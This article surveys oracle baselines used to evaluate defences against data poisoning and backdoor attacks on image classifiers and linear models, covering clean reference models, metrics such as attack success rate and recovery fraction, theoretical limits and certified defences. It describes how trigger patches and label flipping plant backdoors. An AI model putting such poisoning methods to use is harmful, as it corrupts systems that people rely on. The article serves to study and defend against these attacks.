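# Oracle baselines in data poisoning and backdoor research

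## Training-time attacks and the clean models used to judge them

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. In data poisoning, an attacker changes or adds training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Attackers have an opening because developers who collect training data from the open web, or pay outside firms to label it, rarely check it item by item. Researchers have proposed many defences, some of which filter the data before training, while others change the training itself or repair the model afterwards. To score a defence, many papers include an oracle model, a reference model trained with knowledge of the poison that a real defender lacks. Its performance is roughly what the same network would achieve if the attack had never happened or had been completely undone.

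Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, divide training-time attacks by what the attacker must do after training. Some attacks require nothing further. For example, a spammer can fill spam messages with words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on those messages then starts to block legitimate mail too. A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains the attacker's trigger, so the attacker must still put the trigger into the model's input after training.

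### A patch in the corner

For example, an attacker might target a classifier that will be trained on 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker picks 5,000 photographs that do not show airplanes, adds a small white patch to the bottom right corner of each, and changes their labels to "airplane". The poison rate, the share of training examples that the attacker controls, is 10%. During training, the network learns to associate the patch with the label "airplane", whatever else is in the picture. Afterwards, it classifies ordinary photographs normally but labels a photograph of a dog with the patch as "airplane".

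Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, used nearly this attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs. They poisoned only 500 pictures, with a patch covering 0.3% of the pixels in each. The design goes back to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, who first tried it on handwritten digits. Their trigger was a bright pixel or a small pattern of pixels in a corner that is otherwise always dark. In one version, the trigger made the network read each digit as the next one up. The backdoored network misread 0.48% of ordinary digits, against 0.50% for a network trained without the attack, so testing it on ordinary digits would not have revealed the backdoor. It gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of the triggered digits. Gu and his colleagues also found filters in the network's first layer that responded specifically to the trigger.

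Let D be the original data, before the attack. The attacker alters some of its examples. Let P be the set of altered examples and C the set of untouched ones. The victim trains on C and P together, without knowing which examples were altered. Let A be the training procedure, so that A(D) is the model trained on D. This notation follows *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021), which uses it to state the defender's aim of finding a cleaned dataset whose trained model is as close as possible to A(C).

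Poison rates are not always comparable across papers. Jin et al. give the rate as a share of one class, so their "5%" on CIFAR-10 means 250 of the 5,000 images in the class under attack, or 0.5% of the whole training set.

### Three oracle models

Researchers build the reference model from three different datasets, and often call the result simply "oracle" or "clean model" in each case.

| Oracle model | Training data | Pictures in the example |
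|---|---|---|
| Original-data oracle | D, as it was before the attack | 50,000 |
| Clean-subset oracle | C alone, with every poisoned example deleted | 45,000 |
| Corrected-data oracle | C plus the examples in P, restored or relabelled | 50,000 |

The clean-subset oracle is A(C). It represents a defender who removes every poisoned example and no clean ones. Goel and colleagues use it as their gold standard, and Jin and colleagues use it for the "Oracle" column in their results. It trains on less data than the network would have had without the attack, so it does not undo all of the attack's harm. Losing 5,000 pictures out of 50,000 should not hurt much if they are spread over nine classes, but it could hurt much more if they all come from one class. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, test an attack on the dataset Tiny-ImageNet that poisons every training picture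 of the target class. A clean-subset oracle for that attack would have no pictures of the class to learn from, so it would almost never output the class. The attack would therefore fail for a reason unrelated to good defence, and the oracle would misclassify nearly every ordinary picture of that class.

The original-data oracle, A(D), avoids this because it keeps the 5,000 pictures as they were. No filter can be expected to match it exactly, since a filter can only remove pictures, not restore the originals.

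How the corrected-data oracle compares with A(D) depends on the repair. Removing the patches and restoring the old labels gives D again, so the two models have the same training data. If only the labels are fixed, the network trains on 5,000 patched pictures with correct labels, which teaches it to ignore the patch, and it may well do better than A(D) on patched test pictures. Relabelling fully repairs the data when an attack changes only labels, but it has no effect on a clean-label attack, which alters pictures and leaves their labels alone. In *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories*, Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues (2025) use a corrected-data oracle for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. They introduce it as "an upper bound on what can be achieved".

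Whether the attacker replaces examples or adds them also matters. Zhao and Wressnegger assume replacement, so the poisoned set is as large as the original. Gu and colleagues added patched copies and left the source pictures in place. When poison is added this way, deleting it gives back D exactly, so the clean-subset and original-data oracles are the same model.

All of this assumes that A stays fixed, so that only the data differ between the poisoned model and its reference. In some of their digit attacks, however, Gu and his co-authors had to change the step size and batch size to get the poisoned training to converge, so the comparison with their clean network mixes the effect of the poisoned data with that of the new settings. Even with A fixed, two runs on the same data give slightly different models, a difference known as retraining noise.

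### What the scores measure, and against what

A defended model's accuracy means little without the accuracy that the same network reaches when there is no attack. With their defence, Jin and colleagues measured about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 94% on a set of German traffic signs. Training on the full unpoisoned data gave about 93% and 94%, so the defence lowered accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on the traffic signs. To allow this comparison, *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark that pairs 12 attacks with 16 defences, includes the accuracy of normal training for each of its datasets and network designs.

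Three of the scores in backdoor papers matter most for comparing a model with an oracle model, and a good value for one does not guarantee good values for the other two.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. It shows whether the defence has harmed the model's performance on normal inputs. The natural reference is the oracle's clean accuracy. If a network trained on unpoisoned data reaches 93%, the defended model should be compared with that figure rather than 100%.

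Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) defines it as the fraction of triggered inputs that the model misclassifies as the target class. A model with no backdoor can still have an ASR above zero. Suppose the target class is "airplane", the test set has ten classes of equal size, and the tester adds the trigger to every picture. A perfect classifier would label the real airplanes "airplane" and so have an ASR of 10%. For this reason, *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) measures only pictures from the other classes. A clean model's ordinary mistakes also raise its ASR slightly. Jin and his co-authors use a stricter variant of ASR, which counts a picture only if the model classifies it correctly without the trigger. Their clean-subset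 oracle still scored 0.8% to 0.9% when the attack aimed to turn birds into dogs, against 0.0% for turning ships into frogs. They call a defence successful below 1%, so the oracle's score for birds and dogs is already close to the limit.

Corrected accuracy is a model's accuracy, measured against true labels, on the inputs the attack was meant to affect. For a backdoor, those are the triggered inputs, and *BackdoorBench* calls this measure "robust accuracy". For an attack without a trigger, they are ordinary inputs. When Goel and colleagues swapped labels between cats and dogs, for example, they measured corrected accuracy on all test pictures of cats and dogs. A low ASR does not imply a high corrected accuracy. If a defended model labels every dog picture containing the trigger as a frog, and frog is not the attacker's target class, the ASR is zero even though every prediction is wrong.

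The reference value for corrected accuracy has to be the oracle's accuracy on the affected inputs, not on clean ones. Gu and colleagues show the difference in a second experiment, on photographs of American traffic signs. Their trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the attack made the network assign each marked sign to a random wrong class. The oracle, trained without the attack, correctly classified 90.0% of ordinary signs and 82.0% of signs with the square. The backdoored network correctly classified 1.3% of the marked signs. The square therefore lowers accuracy by eight points even without a backdoor, probably because it covers something useful or makes the sign look unfamiliar. A defence that only removes the backdoor should not be expected to recover those eight points.

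### The recovery fraction

To express how far a defence has closed the gap, subtract the poisoned model's score from both the defended score and the oracle's score, and divide:

recovery fraction = (defended score − poisoned score) / (oracle score − poisoned score)

Suppose the poisoned model has a corrected accuracy of 5%, the defended model 80% and the oracle 92%. The defence has gained 75 points out of a possible 87, so the recovery fraction is 75/87, or 86%. The formula also works for ASR, where lower is better, because both differences change sign. A defence that brings ASR from 99% down to 4%, with the oracle at 1%, has a recovery fraction of 95/98, or 97%.

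A wrong reference value directly distorts the result. Suppose a defence raised the traffic-sign network's accuracy on marked signs to 80%. It would have recovered 98% of the loss measured against the clean network's 82.0% on marked signs, but only 89% measured against the 90.0% on ordinary signs.

A plain ratio of defended score to oracle score is simpler, but it gives credit for accuracy that the attack never removed. Goel and colleagues suggest a threshold based on this ratio, counting a method as successful when its corrected accuracy is at least a constant fraction, such as 0.9, of the oracle's. On a network of computer-science co-authors, Kolipaka and colleagues measured accuracy on the affected classes of 44.3% for the manipulated model, 79.3% after their repair method Cognac, and 90.1% for the oracle. The ratio is 88% for the repaired model and 49% for the manipulated model without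 any repair. The recovery fraction is 76% for the repaired model and, by construction, zero for the unrepaired one.

In the same experiments, accuracy on the affected classes of the Cora citation network was 51.4% for the manipulated model, 71.1% for the oracle and 75.5% for the repaired model. This gives a recovery fraction of 122%, so the oracle was not a strict upper bound. However, the repair lowered accuracy on the remaining classes from 60.6% to 56.6%, while the oracle scored 60.7%. A recovery fraction calculated only on the affected classes does not reflect this loss.

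The fraction is least reliable when the attack has done little measurable harm, because the denominator is then small. Vedernikov (2026), in *Not Every Subject Should Stay*, uses the same formula under the name "oracle-gap recovery" for noisy data with no attacker. A network predicts from video how engaged a person is, and the repair removes the influence of people whose clips seem to do more harm than good in training. On one dataset, the repair raised accuracy from 68.91% to 70.49%, while a model retrained without those people reached 70.68%, so the recovery was 1.58/1.77, or 89%. If the retrained model had scored half a percentage point higher, the recovery would have been 70%. In the illustrative backdoor example, where the denominator is 87 points, the same half point would barely change the fraction.

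The recovery fraction works worst for clean accuracy, because a good backdoor barely changes that accuracy. In Gu et al.'s digit-recognition experiment, the backdoored network was 99.52% accurate and the clean one 99.50%. A defence that lowered accuracy to 99.40% would have a "recovery" of 600%. Vedernikov avoids such results by computing the fraction only when the oracle is more accurate than the starting model. For clean accuracy, it makes more sense to report the difference from the oracle in percentage points.

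### Other meanings of "oracle"

Statisticians used the term "oracle" before backdoor researchers did. In *Ideal Spatial Adaptation by Wavelet Shrinkage* (1994), David Donoho and Iain Johnstone studied how to recover a curve from noisy measurements. Their oracle provides the settings of the method that best suit the curve, which an analyst cannot know from the noisy data alone, but it does not provide the curve itself. They judged practical estimators by how close they came to the error achievable with the oracle's help. An oracle model in backdoor research has a similarly limited advantage, because its builder knows which training examples the attacker poisoned, but the model has no access to the test answers and still makes ordinary mistakes.

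An oracle defence, unlike an oracle model, is trained on data that may contain poison, but it is given some true fact about the clean data. One example is a filter that is given the true average of each class and discards training points far from it. Theorists have proved limits on the damage an attacker can do to such a defence. Its score can still be well below that of any oracle model, because some poison may pass the filter.

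"Oracle" can also mean whatever identifies the bad examples, which may be a human expert who gives the true label on request or another model. Zhao and Wressnegger train what they call an oracle for poisonous samples. They start from the half of the training set with the lowest loss, where poisoned examples tend to collect because networks learn them easily. They train a model on that half, make it unlearn the rest, and repeat until the model has learned the backdoor and little else. Their loss for an example is a constant times (1 − p), where p is the probability that the model assigns to the example's label. They mark an example as poisoned when its loss is below half the maximum, which means p is above one half. After a further sorting step to recover clean pictures of the target class, they train the final model on the examples judged clean. This oracle uses no privileged knowledge, and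 it would be useless as a standard for a defended model because it is close to the opposite of a clean reference.

Vedernikov's oracle looks more like a clean-subset oracle because it retrains from scratch without the removed people, but their labels aren't known to be wrong. The method removes people because the first model had a high average loss on their clips, and retraining measures only the effect of removing them. On the dataset described above, leaving out the three people with the highest average loss raised accuracy by 1.77 points, and leaving out the top five raised it by 1.49.

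## Limits proved in theory and tests of fully informed defences

An oracle model shows what a network can learn from clean data. A defence has to start from poisoned data, and for some attacks no defence can match the oracle's score. Theorists proved this long before anyone put a backdoor into a deep neural network. Later researchers ran experiments in which they gave a defence information that a real defender lacks and measured how much damage remained.

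### Two rules behind one poisoned dataset

The basic result comes from Kearns and Li's 1993 paper *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, which studies a learner that receives examples one at a time. With probability b, the poison rate, an attacker replaces an example with anything they like; otherwise the example is clean. The attacker knows the true rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power.

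The argument needs two candidate rules that disagree somewhere. Suppose a spam filter learns from 10,000 labelled emails, and the only open question is whether shop newsletters count as spam. The two rules agree on all other mail. Newsletters make up 5.26% of clean mail, and the attacker controls 5% of the examples. The attacker uses all of them for newsletters with the wrong label. On average, the filter then receives this training set:

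| Training emails | If newsletters are spam | If newsletters are legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletters with the label "spam" | 500, all clean | 500, all poisoned |
| Newsletters with the label "legitimate" | 500, all poisoned | 500, all clean |
| Other mail | 9,000, all clean | 9,000, all clean |

The counts are the same in both columns, so the filter can't determine from the data which rule is true. In general, let e be the share of newsletters in clean mail. Clean newsletters arrive with probability (1 − b)e and poisoned ones with probability b. These probabilities are equal when e = b/(1 − b). Whichever label the filter chooses, it misclassifies every newsletter in one of the two cases, and its error in that case is b/(1 − b). This is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. At b = 5%, it is 500 to 9,500, or about 5.3%. More computing power doesn't help, and neither does a larger sample,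 because the numbers of clean and poisoned newsletters grow in proportion.

An oracle model trained on the clean emails would see only the correct label on the newsletters and could reach zero error. The bound limits what a learner can guarantee, so a filter that always treats newsletters as spam would still, by luck, be perfect in one of the two cases.

Kearns and Li's own proof uses four points and separate streams of positive and negative examples, but the attacker uses the same strategy. They state the result as a limit on the poison rate, which must stay below e/(1 + e) for a learner to guarantee error below e. To guarantee error below 10%, for example, the poison rate must stay below about 9.1%.

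A learner can halve the error by randomizing its answers. If the filter flips a coin for each newsletter, it gets half of them wrong whichever rule is true, and its error is 2.6%. Blanc (2026) recounts in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues proved in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* that no learner can guarantee an error below half of b/(1 − b). With samples of a practical size, however, they could reach only six-sevenths of b/(1 − b), which is 4.5% in the example. Blanc found a learner that comes as close as desired to half with a reasonable number of examples. The full limit of b/(1 − b) therefore applies to rules that always give the same answer to the same input, as an ordinary classifier does.

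### Attackers who choose which examples to corrupt

In Kearns and Li's model, the attacker may replace only randomly selected examples. In a stronger model, called "nasty noise", the attacker sees the complete clean dataset and then chooses which examples to corrupt. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, point out that this model is closely related to data poisoning.

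The limit for ordinary classifiers rises to 2b. Suppose newsletters make up 10% of the mail, or 1,000 of the 10,000 emails. If the attacker flips the labels of 500 of them, the labels again split evenly, but the contested region is now 10% of all mail. Blanc proved a limit of 1.5b for learners that can make random choices, or 7.5% in the example. That limit drops to b, or 5%, if the learner knows how the inputs are distributed or has a trustworthy sample of unlabelled inputs.

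If newsletters make up only 5% of the mail, the attacker can even overwrite all 500 of them with irrelevant messages. A clean-subset oracle then has no newsletters to learn from, as with the Tiny-ImageNet attack that poisons a whole class.

Defences that must run in a reasonable time can fall far short of the oracle. Blanc and colleagues assume, as most cryptographers do, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. They prove that for any number r, however large, there is a learning problem that a fast algorithm can learn to high accuracy when the attacker corrupts a random share b of the examples. If the attacker can choose which examples to corrupt, no fast algorithm gets even 51% accuracy on the same problem, even when the corruption rate is only b/r. Guessing gives 50%, and training on clean data gives high accuracy. The problem is artificial, built from pseudorandom functions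 and error-correcting codes, so it is a poor guide to how image classifiers will behave. But the result does rule out a general guarantee that a fast defence can get close to the oracle whenever the poison rate is low.

### Why a particular attack may be easier to undo

In the newsletter example, the contested region was exactly the right size for the attacker. A real attacker has to work with the data as they are. If newsletters made up 20% of clean mail, the filter would receive 1,900 correct labels against the attacker's 500, and a simple majority vote would classify newsletters correctly. If they made up 1%, the attacker could outnumber the 95 correct labels, but the resulting error would be only 1%.

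The attacker also has to concentrate the poison. If annotators mislabelled 5% of all examples at random, only about 26 of roughly 526 newsletters would have the wrong label. Blanc and colleagues note that many fast learning algorithms can be adapted to reach arbitrarily high accuracy under random label errors, as long as the error rate is below one half. The poison rate alone therefore doesn't determine how much of the damage a defence can repair.

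Outside information matters even more, because a single newsletter with a label known to be correct would let the learner decide between the two rules. The learner in the proof has no such example, but real defenders often have a small set of trusted examples or some idea of what an attack looks like.

Blanc adds a more technical reason. The proofs for ordinary classifiers place all the disagreement on a single "heavy" point, an input that appears repeatedly in the data. When no input is that common, a coin-flipping rule can be turned into an ordinary classifier with nearly the same error, so the lower limits apply to ordinary classifiers too. Image data are probably closer to this case, because photographs rarely repeat exactly.

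Finally, all these limits apply to error on ordinary inputs. A backdoor changes a model's behaviour on triggered inputs, which clean data hardly ever contain, so the limits do not set a minimum attack success rate (ASR) for a defended model.

### A statistical definition of a successful backdoor

The definition of a backdoor attack can include a comparison with a clean model. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, ICLR 2024) analyses a problem with two classes, 0 and 1. The attacker poisons each training example with probability b, adding a fixed vector, the trigger, to the input and setting the label to 0. The model estimates the probability that an input belongs to class 1. Its risk is its loss averaged over test inputs and over the training sets it might have received.

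The analysis involves three risks. One is the poisoned model's risk on clean inputs, measured against the true class probabilities. Another is its risk on triggered inputs, measured against the attacker's label, so that a low value means the backdoor works. The benchmark is the risk on clean inputs of a model trained on the same number of clean examples, which makes it an original-data oracle in all but name. An attack is successful if

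max(poisoned model's clean risk, poisoned model's triggered risk) ≲ clean model's clean risk.

The symbol ≲ means that, as the training set grows, the left side stays below some constant multiple of the right side. A poisoned model whose risk was always five times the clean model's would therefore satisfy the condition, although anyone comparing the two on a test set would notice the difference. Experimenters who call a backdoor successful usually mean something stricter, that the two models have nearly equal accuracy.

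The main upper bounds are easiest to read for common losses such as squared error. Let R be the poisoned model's risk on the mixture of clean and poisoned data that it trained on. Let T be the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from the average of its class, measured along the trigger's direction, for whichever class makes this larger. With a constant C that depends on the loss, the bounds are

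clean risk ≤ (R + C·T)/(1 − b)

triggered risk ≤ (R + C·T)/b.

At a poison rate of 5%, the bound for clean inputs multiplies the same numerator by about 1.05, while the bound for triggered inputs multiplies it by 20. The theory therefore gives a much stronger guarantee of good behaviour on clean inputs than of a working backdoor. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern with handwritten digits. With 0.1% poison, the network was 99% accurate on clean digits but gave the attacker's answer on only 41% of triggered ones. With 1% poison, the figures were 98% and 92%.

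They also prove lower bounds on both risks, which rise with the density of clean data about one trigger-length from the class average. If the trigger moves images into a region already full of clean ones, the same inputs have conflicting labels and the model cannot fit both labels. The best trigger therefore points in the direction where clean data vary least. For normally distributed data, the square of the trigger's length must grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training examples. If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction works.

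These results assume that clean data thin out with distance from the class average in every direction, as in a normal distribution, and that the loss changes smoothly with the prediction. The upper bounds also assume that the trigger is long compared with the distance between the two class averages along the trigger's direction. The results for growing training sets also assume that a learner improves on the poisoned mixture at the same rate as on clean data. This last assumption is important because it requires the learner to be flexible enough to pick up the backdoor while still learning the main task.

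In practice, a trigger can be too faint to work well. Corner pixels hardly vary across images of handwritten digits, so the theory suggests that almost any patch there should work. Wang and his co-authors poisoned 5% of the training data with a two-by-two-pixel patch in the corner and varied its brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. At a brightness of 1, the network classified 82% of clean digits correctly and gave the attacker's answer on 72% of triggered ones. Both figures reached 99% only at a brightness of 30. The theorem applies as the training set grows without limit, and a real network trained on a fixed number of digits apparently needs a stronger signal.

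The newsletter attacker succeeds by placing poison on top of clean data so that their labels conflict, while Wang's backdoor attacker succeeds by avoiding this conflict, placing poison where there are no clean data. Poison that lies apart from the other data should be easier to filter out, at least for a defender who knows where the clean data are.

### A filter that knows the true class averages

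*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies a defender with that kind of knowledge, but against attackers who want to raise the overall error and use no trigger. The attacker knows the defence and all the clean data, and adds poisoned points without changing existing ones. The defender deletes outliers and trains a linear support vector machine on the rest.

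The filter has two parts, both built on the centroids, the average inputs of the two classes. The sphere filter deletes a point that lies too far from the centroid of its labelled class. The slab filter draws a line through the two centroids, measures how far along this line the point lies from its own class's centroid, and deletes it if the distance is too great. In symbols, with μ for the centroid of the point's class and μ′ for that of the other class, a point x survives if

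‖x − μ‖ ≤ r and |⟨x − μ, μ − μ′⟩| ≤ s.

A defender can set the thresholds r and s to keep, for example, 70% of the clean data. The oracle version of the defence uses the true centroids for μ and μ′, which poisoned data cannot move.

Steinhardt and his co-authors looked for an upper bound on the test loss an attacker could cause, because trying known attacks would not show how bad the worst one could be. If a model doesn't overfit, its loss on test data is close to its loss on the clean training data. The clean training loss is no larger than the loss on clean and poisoned data together, because losses are never negative. The attacker chooses points that survive the filter to make this combined loss as large as possible, and the defender then picks the model that makes it as small as possible. The value of this game is the minimax loss, M.

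Computing M directly would mean searching over every possible poisoned dataset. The authors reverse the order of play, so that the defender commits to a model θ and the attacker responds. The attacker then has a simple best response, which is to find the one surviving point with the highest loss and repeat it. This gives a quantity that is never less than M, whatever the model:

U(θ) = average loss on the clean data + ε × highest loss of any point that survives the filter.

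Here ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones.

A single algorithm then produces both a bound and an attack. It starts with an untrained model, finds the worst surviving point for that model, and adds the point to a list. It then calculates U and adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the clean data and the new point. It repeats these steps once for every poisoned point the attacker may add. The lowest value of U is an upper bound on M. The list of points is an actual attack, and the combined loss after training on it is a lower bound on M. For convex losses, the gap between the bounds shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. If the gap is small, no attack can be much more damaging than the one the algorithm found.

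The image tests used MNIST-1-7, about 13,000 handwritten ones and sevens, and Dogfish, 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish represented by features from a pretrained network. The text test used 25,000 IMDB film reviews, each represented by which of about 90,000 words it contained. The table gives the error on ordinary test examples. Poison percentages are relative to the amount of clean data, so "30%" means that poison makes up about 23% of the combined training data.

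| Dataset | Poison added | Error without poison | True centroids | Centroids from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 30% | 1% | at most 4% (certified 7%) | 40% |
| Dogfish | 30% | 1% | at most 4% (certified 10%) | 22% |
| IMDB | 3% | 12% | 23% | not tested |

The 4% is the worst result of any attack tested, including label flipping and an earlier gradient-descent attack. The certified figures are meant to cover every possible attack, but they hold only if test and training losses are close and if the clean points that the filter removes have little effect on the model.

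If the defender estimates centroids from the poisoned data, the attacker can move the filter. Steinhardt and colleagues found that the best attack on MNIST-1-7 put almost all its poison in one spot. This shifted the estimated centroid and rotated the slab until the filter accepted that spot, although it lay far over on the other class's side. The attack needed a lot of poison, and at 5% or less the researchers could still certify that both image datasets were safe.

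On IMDB, 750 fake reviews nearly doubled the error, to 23%, even though the filter used the true centroids. The dataset contains many words that are irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, which makes it easier for an attacker to write harmful reviews that stay within the permitted distances. The worst case may be higher than 23%, because the researchers could only approximate the best attack on text and their upper bound was well above that figure.

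These results can be compared with the malicious-noise limit, because ε is the same ratio of poisoned to clean examples as b/(1 − b). With 30% added poison, the limit gives a worst-case error of 30%, but the error on MNIST-1-7 stayed at or below 4%. Its two classes are far apart, and the defence uses the true centroids, which the learner in the proof does not have. With 3% added poison, the limit is only 3%, but the error on IMDB rose by 11 points. The comparison is rough because Kearns and Li's limit applies when some available rule fits the clean data perfectly, and no linear rule does so for these reviews. Even so, a different learner could perhaps do much better on the same poisoned reviews.

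### What the failure or success of an informed defence proves

Steinhardt and his co-authors test a defence that nobody can deploy because "if even an oracle can be attacked, then we should be worried". The IMDB result shows that this filter, followed by this classifier, is inadequate for this dataset even with perfect centroids, so estimating the centroids better would not solve the problem. The result doesn't rule out other defences. A language model might recognise the fake reviews as gibberish, for instance, and the paper suggests testing such a filter.

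On MNIST-1-7 the oracle defence looked excellent, but the version that a defender could actually use had ten times the error. The experiment shows that knowing the true centroids would help, but not whether anyone can get them from poisoned data. A defender under attack cannot compute the certificate either, because the algorithm needs the clean dataset. The certificate is meant for the design stage, when a developer can test a defence on datasets known to be clean.

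A certificate of low average error also gives no protection against backdoors, which barely affect the error on ordinary images.

The certificates are limited to convex losses, such as that of the linear classifier in these tests. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum, so the defender can count on finding the best model for the data. The loss of a deep network has local minima that are not global, and an attacker might steer training into a bad one. The upper bound is then no longer valid, though the algorithm may still be useful for finding attacks. The oracle models in most backdoor papers are deep networks, so these certificates don't apply to them.

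### An edit that knows the trigger

For deep networks, the evidence on informed defences comes only from experiments. In *InstantForget*, Yu (2026) tested a popular idea for repairing a backdoored network without retraining it. The trigger is thought to shift the network's internal features in a particular direction, so removing that direction should remove the backdoor.

Yu tested this edit under the best possible conditions, using ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate. For each attack, Yu took the features of 5,000 training pictures with and without the trigger, subtracted one set from the other, and found the main directions of the difference. The edit removed these directions from the features just before the final layer. Yu tried 54 combinations of how many directions to remove and how strongly to remove them, and chose the one with the lowest sum of ASR and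 lost clean accuracy.

Of the four attacks, BadNets adds a small patch to the image, WaNet warps the image slightly, Blended mixes in a faint second image, and SIG adds a wave pattern. The table shows the ASR after each treatment, averaged over three training runs.

| Attack | No repair | Edit given the trigger's features | InstantForget | Retraining on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.3% | 13.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
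| WaNet | 99.9% | 68.3% | 27.7% | 7.0% |
| Blended | 100.0% | 88.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SIG | 100.0% | 94.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Measured against clean retraining, the edit's recovery fraction is 86% for BadNets, 34% for WaNet, 11% for Blended and 6% for SIG. The edit found the right direction in all four cases, since the main direction of the difference between features with and without the trigger was almost parallel to the one that the final layer uses to recognise the target class. Removing this direction lowered the target class's score, but for most images with a WaNet, Blended or SIG trigger, the score's lead had been so large that it remained the highest. Two other edits that also received the features with and without the trigger did worse, with an average ASR above 99%.

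The 94.1% for SIG is the best that removing directions achieved with ideal information. It shows the limit of that method, and the edit's results alone don't establish that three of these backdoors are nearly permanent. Training the same network on clean data shows the limit set by the data, here an ASR of 0.2% with 95.3% clean accuracy. The gap might be due to the method, or to the poisoned network having lost something that no repair could restore. Telling these apart requires another method that starts from the same poisoned network.

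Yu's own method, InstantForget, is such a test. It learns what normal features look like from clean pictures and sets a threshold that flags the most unusual 10% of them. At test time, whenever a picture's features exceed the threshold, it replaces them with the average features of clean pictures from outside the target class. It needs to know the target class, and Yu chose its settings once with the help of some triggered pictures, but it never receives the trigger's features when it is fitted to a network. It still reduced the ASR for Blended and SIG to zero. The better-informed edit had hardly made a difference on these attacks, so its failure was due to the edit's method.

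InstantForget reduced clean accuracy from 95.4% to 89.2%. In two of the eight network designs that Yu tested, the average ASR stayed above 70% because the threshold missed most of the triggered pictures. When the attacker also controlled training and kept the features of triggered pictures close to normal, the ASR after the repair was 99.6%.

At the setting Yu used, every flagged picture gets the same replacement features and therefore the same label, so even the zeros in the table don't mean that the method matched the clean network. When Yu applied the replacement to all pictures as a check, clean accuracy was 9.8%, no better than guessing among ten classes. For Blended and SIG, the method flagged nearly every triggered picture. Those pictures come from nine classes of about equal size, so the corrected accuracy must be about 11%. Yet the method's ASR on these two attacks is slightly lower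 than that of retraining on clean data.

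## Image-classifier experiments that compare defences with clean training

Yu's repair starts from a network that has already learned the backdoor. Other defences filter the training data and then train a new network, which makes their results easier to compare with an oracle model, also trained from scratch. Jin and colleagues made this comparison in 165 attack scenarios on CIFAR-10 and the German traffic sign dataset, with an undefended, a defended and an oracle network for each scenario.

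Their filter relies on the observation that training on poisoned pictures does not help a network classify clean ones, and vice versa. The filter trains a network on part of the data, keeps the pictures that the network fits best, and repeats this with a shrinking selection until about 12% of CIFAR-10 remains. Ideally, this group is entirely clean or entirely poisoned. The filter sets the group aside and repeats the search on the remaining data until it has eight groups. After three passes it has 24 groups and trains a small network on each. These networks vote on every picture, and the filter keeps a picture if the most common vote matches its label or if its loss is in the lower half of its class. On CIFAR-10, a further round of training recovers some clean pictures that the vote excluded.

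### What the "Oracle" column contains

Jin and his co-authors want the defended network to match the clean-subset oracle, A(C), but in their main text they measure the two-point accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 against the original-data oracle, A(D). In their appendix, they add an "Oracle" result for every scenario but describe it only as training on clean data, which could mean either A(C) or A(D).

The oracle column must be the clean-subset oracle, because its accuracy falls when the attacker poisons many more pictures. A(D) doesn't depend on how many pictures the attacker poisons, so its accuracy should be the same in every scenario apart from retraining noise. In 105 of the CIFAR-10 scenarios the attacker poisons at most 1,000 pictures, and the oracle scored between 92.9% and 93.4%. The other 12 use an "all-to-all" attack, which adds the trigger to a share of every class and moves each label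 a fixed number of places along the list of classes. At a 20% share, this poisons 10,000 pictures, and the oracle scored between 92.2% and 92.5% in all four versions, evidently because it had lost a fifth of its data.

The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the versions of each attack.

| Attack | Poisoned pictures | Oracle | No defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class into another, 10% | 500 | 93.1% | 92.9% | 90.7% |
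| All-to-all, 5% | 2,500 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 90.6% |
| All-to-all, 10% | 5,000 | 92.7% | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| All-to-all, 20% | 10,000 | 92.3% | 92.8% | 89.4% |

In the last row, the undefended network's clean accuracy is half a point higher than the oracle's. The 10,000 poisoned pictures have wrong labels, but each wrong label depends on the object in the picture, so the network still has to recognise the object to predict the label. It therefore probably learns useful features from these pictures, which are left out of the oracle's training data. The oracle is still much better overall, because the undefended network has an ASR of about 90%.

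### What each comparison charges to the defence

Comparing a filter with A(D) penalises it for the poison it misses, the clean pictures it deletes by mistake, and the poisoned pictures it rightly deletes but cannot restore. Comparing it with A(C) penalises it only for the first two. With 500 poisoned pictures, the choice of baseline hardly matters. With 10,000, the defence is 3.6 points below the 93.0% reached with the full unpoisoned data but only 2.9 points below the clean-subset oracle, because no filter could have avoided the other 0.7 points.

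Most of the network's shortfall against the oracle comes from deleting clean pictures. In the scenarios with 500 poisoned pictures, the filter missed between 2 and 47 of them but deleted about 3,800 clean ones, and the network finished 2.4 points below the oracle. The number of deletions alone can't explain this gap, because in the 10% all-to-all attack the oracle trained without 5,000 randomly chosen pictures and lost only about 0.4 points. The filter tends to delete pictures whose labels its small networks fail to predict, and these are probably the unusual examples that a network learns most from.

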